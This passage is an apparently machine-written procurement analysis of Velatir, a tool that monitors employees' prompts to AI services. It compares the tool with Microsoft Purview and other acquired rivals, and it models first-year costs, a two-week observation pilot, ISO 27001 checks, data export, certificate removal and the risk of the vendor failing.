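| August 2025 | Prompt Security | SentinelOne agreed to buy it | About $250 million |
| September 2025 | CalypsoAI, Ireland | F5 agreed to buy it | $180 million |
| September 2025 | Lakera, Switzerland | Check Point agreed to buy it | About $300 million |
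| January 2026 | WitnessAI | Raised money to monitor and control companies' AI use | $58 million |
| 2026 | White Circle, France | Raised seed money | About $11 million |

Prompt Security is the closest match to Velatir, because it also monitors what employees send to AI services. White Circle is closer to Velatir's older business, since its software checks the inputs and outputs of AI models that companies build into their own products. White Circle's seed round was about twice the size of Velatir's.

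These deals support the argument that companies will eventually get AI controls as part of a larger product. SentinelOne already had software on its customers' computers, so they could add AI monitoring without installing another program or vetting another supplier. Microsoft can include AI controls in a licence that the customer already pays for. Large suppliers also have more money to keep up with new AI tools. Netskope raised $908 million when it went public in September 2025, about 120 times Velatir's total funding.

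Competition law may not protect a rival as small as Velatir in time. Slack complained to the European Commission in July 2020 that Microsoft was bundling its chat program, Teams, with Office. The Commission accepted Microsoft's binding commitments to sell Office without Teams in September 2025, more than five years later.

The argument for an independent product is that Microsoft sells its own AI assistant, Copilot, and so has less reason than Velatir to help customers compare it with ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, or to show them when half their Copilot licences go unused. FinTech Global reports that Velatir's dashboard separates free from paid use so that customers can find overlapping subscriptions. This could be valuable to a company whose departments have each chosen their own AI tools, even if Microsoft's Purview were just as good at stopping leaks.

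Like any independent European supplier, though, Velatir could be bought by a company from outside Europe. Lakera and CalypsoAI were both European until an Israeli company agreed to buy Lakera and an American company agreed to buy CalypsoAI.

A company that already has the Microsoft licence and mainly wants to stop card numbers and passwords from leaking will probably choose the bundled tools. Velatir's best chance is with firms that use many AI services, lack that licence, or need a European supplier for a specific reason. A browser extension is also easier to replace than a network-security system, so such a firm can buy Velatir for a year without committing itself for much longer.

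### What Velatir would cost a 300-person firm

Suppose a firm of 300 people is choosing between Velatir's browser extension and Purview. The firm uses Microsoft 365 Business Premium, and its staff use AI mostly in the browser. Each person sends ten prompts a day.

Staff time could cost more than the software. At the error rates assumed earlier for the company with 20,000 prompts a day, 3,000 prompts a day would produce about 86 alarms, 59 of them false. Spending two minutes on each alarm would take 2.9 hours a day, or roughly 630 hours over 220 working days. At €50 an hour, that is almost €32,000, twice the estimated price of the software. The firm should therefore have a person review only a small share of the alarms.

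The table is based on the firm reviewing one alarm in ten and spending 90 hours on the legal work, installation and pilot, plus 100 hours a year on adjusting rules and answering staff questions.

| First-year cost | Velatir | Purview as an add-on | Purview already licensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | €15,400 | €30,800 | €0 |
| Setting up | €4,500 | €4,500 | €4,500 |
| Running it | €5,000 | €5,000 | €5,000 |
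| Reviewing alarms | €3,200 | €3,200 | €3,200 |
| Total | €28,100 | €43,500 | €12,700 |

Purview may take longer to set up because it has many more settings, and Velatir's quotation could easily differ from the estimate by half. The choice depends most on which licence the firm already has. Velatir looks cheaper for this firm, but if the firm had E5, Velatir would have to offer something worth about €15,400 a year that Purview does not.

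To judge whether €28,100 is worth spending, the firm can divide it by the cost of a serious leak. If losing a client over a leaked contract would cost €300,000, Velatir has to reduce the yearly chance of that by 9.4 percentage points to pay for itself. If Velatir also helps the firm cancel 40 duplicate AI subscriptions at €20 a month each, the firm saves €9,600 a year, and the reduction needed falls to 6.2 points.

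According to the SANS Institute, IBM's 2025 report on data breaches found that a breach cost about $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of shadow AI. Shadow AI may not explain the whole difference, because careless companies may have both more of it and more expensive breaches. The firm should therefore use its own estimate of what a lost client would cost.

### A two-week pilot in observation mode

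Velatir advises companies to observe before blocking, so the firm could install the browser extension for 50 people chosen at random from each department, since volunteers would probably use AI more than their colleagues. The firm has to inform the people it selects first, and in Denmark the six weeks' notice may apply.

The firm should switch Data Protector to Observer before anyone starts. It should also turn on storage of prompt text for the two weeks, because nobody can check whether an alarm was right without it. This setting covers the whole organisation, but only the 50 people in the pilot will have the extension. The notice to them should mention the storage and give the date the firm will delete the text.

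Fifty people would send about 5,000 prompts in ten working days. On the earlier assumptions, 50 of those prompts would contain something sensitive, and the software would raise 45 true alarms and 99 false ones. One person could read all 144 in about five hours. Staff who know about the monitoring may be more careful, so risky use will probably be lower during the pilot than it was before.

To measure missed leaks, the firm should send the same 200 prompts containing invented sensitive data through Velatir and a trial of Purview, which can also run without blocking. If CultureAI's free assessment allows it, the firm can test that product too, which would take a few more hours.

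The firm should write down what would justify buying before it sees any results. Reasonable limits might be:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Velatir catches at least 180 of the 200 test prompts and wrongly flags no more than 25 real ones | Buy, starting with a one-year contract |
| Velatir catches most of them but raises many false alarms | Buy only if the rules for passwords and card numbers are accurate enough to use alone |
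| Purview catches at least as many, and the firm has or needs its licence anyway | Use Purview |
| Staff mostly use unapproved chatbots for ordinary work | Pay for an approved AI service first |
| Staff already use approved services and send almost nothing sensitive | Spend the money on training and repeat the pilot in a year |

If some staff use Copilot in Word or Claude Code, a few of them should also test the desktop client, because it has practical problems that a browser-only trial would miss. Velatir states that on Windows the client must restart whenever the computer connects to or leaves a VPN, an encrypted connection to the company's network. The commands that start or stop the client require administrator rights, so a consultant who opens a VPN from a hotel may need the IT department's help each time.

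Velatir's client lets traffic from some applications through without reading it, so the testers should send a prompt from every application the firm relies on and check whether it appears in the dashboard. If an application works normally but its prompt doesn't appear, Velatir isn't covering that application.

### Reading the ISO 27001 certificate

The firm should ask for Velatir's ISO 27001 certificate during the pilot, because FinTech Global reported that Velatir is certified but didn't give the certifier, date or scope (the part of the business that the auditors examined). A certificate that covered only Velatir's office in Odense would reveal little about the security of the servers that process prompts.

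Other companies' certificates show what to look for. KPMG IT Certification's *Certificate of Registration* (2026), issued to the Danish hosting company Sentia, lists the services it covers, expires in June 2029 and gives an address for checking that it is still valid. BSI's public directory entry, *MITHRA-AI Solutions B.V*, gives the scope as the design, development and support of one software platform. Velatir's certificate should be as specific about its own product and should name Velatir ApS, not only its hosting company.

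According to Salesforce's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Certificate*, certificates last three years, with a smaller audit every year. The firm should ask Velatir for the date of its latest audit, because the product changed in early 2026 and an audit from 2025 may have examined mainly the approval kit. It should also ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the security measures Velatir has adopted and explains why it left others out.

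Velatir has also written about how the company's features help customers meet ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. This is different from Velatir holding a certificate itself.

### Getting the data out and the certificate off

Velatir advertises that customers can export logs and insights, but its April documentation index had no page on exporting data or ending the service. A firm piloting Velatir can ask for an export and try to open it without Velatir's software. A useful export would include the traces, reviewers' decisions, lists of approved services and the instructions the firm has written. If the firm encrypts stored prompts with its own key, it must keep that key for as long as it needs the exported text.

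Deleting data may be harder than exporting it, because Velatir promises that nobody can edit or delete its audit logs, while the GDPR requires a processor to delete or return personal data when the contract ends. Velatir presumably deletes the whole log when a customer leaves, and the contract should set a deadline for deleting the log and its backups.

A firm that used only the browser extension has no root certificate to remove. Velatir's *Download and install* says that uninstalling the desktop client on Windows also removes the certificate from the computer's list of trusted certificates. The page's command for uninstalling without user involvement still has a placeholder for the product code, so the IT department will need the real code before it can use the command on 300 computers.

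Velatir supplies a script that removes the client and the certificate from a Mac. But for company-managed Macs, Velatir recommends installing the certificate through a configuration profile, a file of settings that the IT department sends to each computer. A certificate installed that way normally stays until the IT department withdraws the profile, so the script alone would not remove it.

Software developers' computers need another check because some programming tools keep their own lists of trusted certificates. Velatir tells customers how to add its certificate to Java's list, but doesn't mention removing it when describing how to uninstall. It also doesn't mention the private key file that it has the IT department copy to every computer if a company uses its own certificate authority. The firm should delete that file itself and then search a few computers for the certificate's fingerprint,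 a short code that identifies it.

### If Velatir fails or someone buys it

Velatir might run out of money during the contract, since its funding may last little more than a year without further sales or investment. The direct loss to the firm would be modest. If it paid €15,400 in advance and Velatir failed after three months, it would have paid about €11,600 for service it never received, and would probably recover little of that. Paying quarterly would limit the loss to one quarter's fee.

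It is more important to know what the software does when it can't reach Velatir's servers. Velatir describes this for the desktop client but not for the browser extension, which might let every prompt through or block them all. A tester can find out in ten minutes by blocking Velatir's server address on one computer and sending a harmless prompt to an approved chatbot. The customer also needs a way to remove the extension from every computer on the same day.

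The firm should also remove the desktop client, because an abandoned client would keep looking for updates from a system that someone else might have taken over. It should do this while Velatir can still answer questions, ideally as soon as the firm learns that the service will close.

Velatir advertises that customers can host the product themselves. This might let a firm keep using it if Velatir failed, but only if the firm already had a complete copy, the right to keep using it and someone able to maintain it. For a firm of 300 people, this would probably be more trouble than switching to another supplier.

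Judging by similar start-ups, Velatir is at least as likely to be sold as to fail. A new owner might raise the price, move the data or fold the product into a larger package that the firm doesn't want. The firm should ask for a right to leave if Velatir comes under non-European control, a fixed price for the length of the contract and at least six months' notice before the product is shut down. Velatir is still looking for customers it can name, so it may be more willing to agree to these terms with a firm of 300 now than later.
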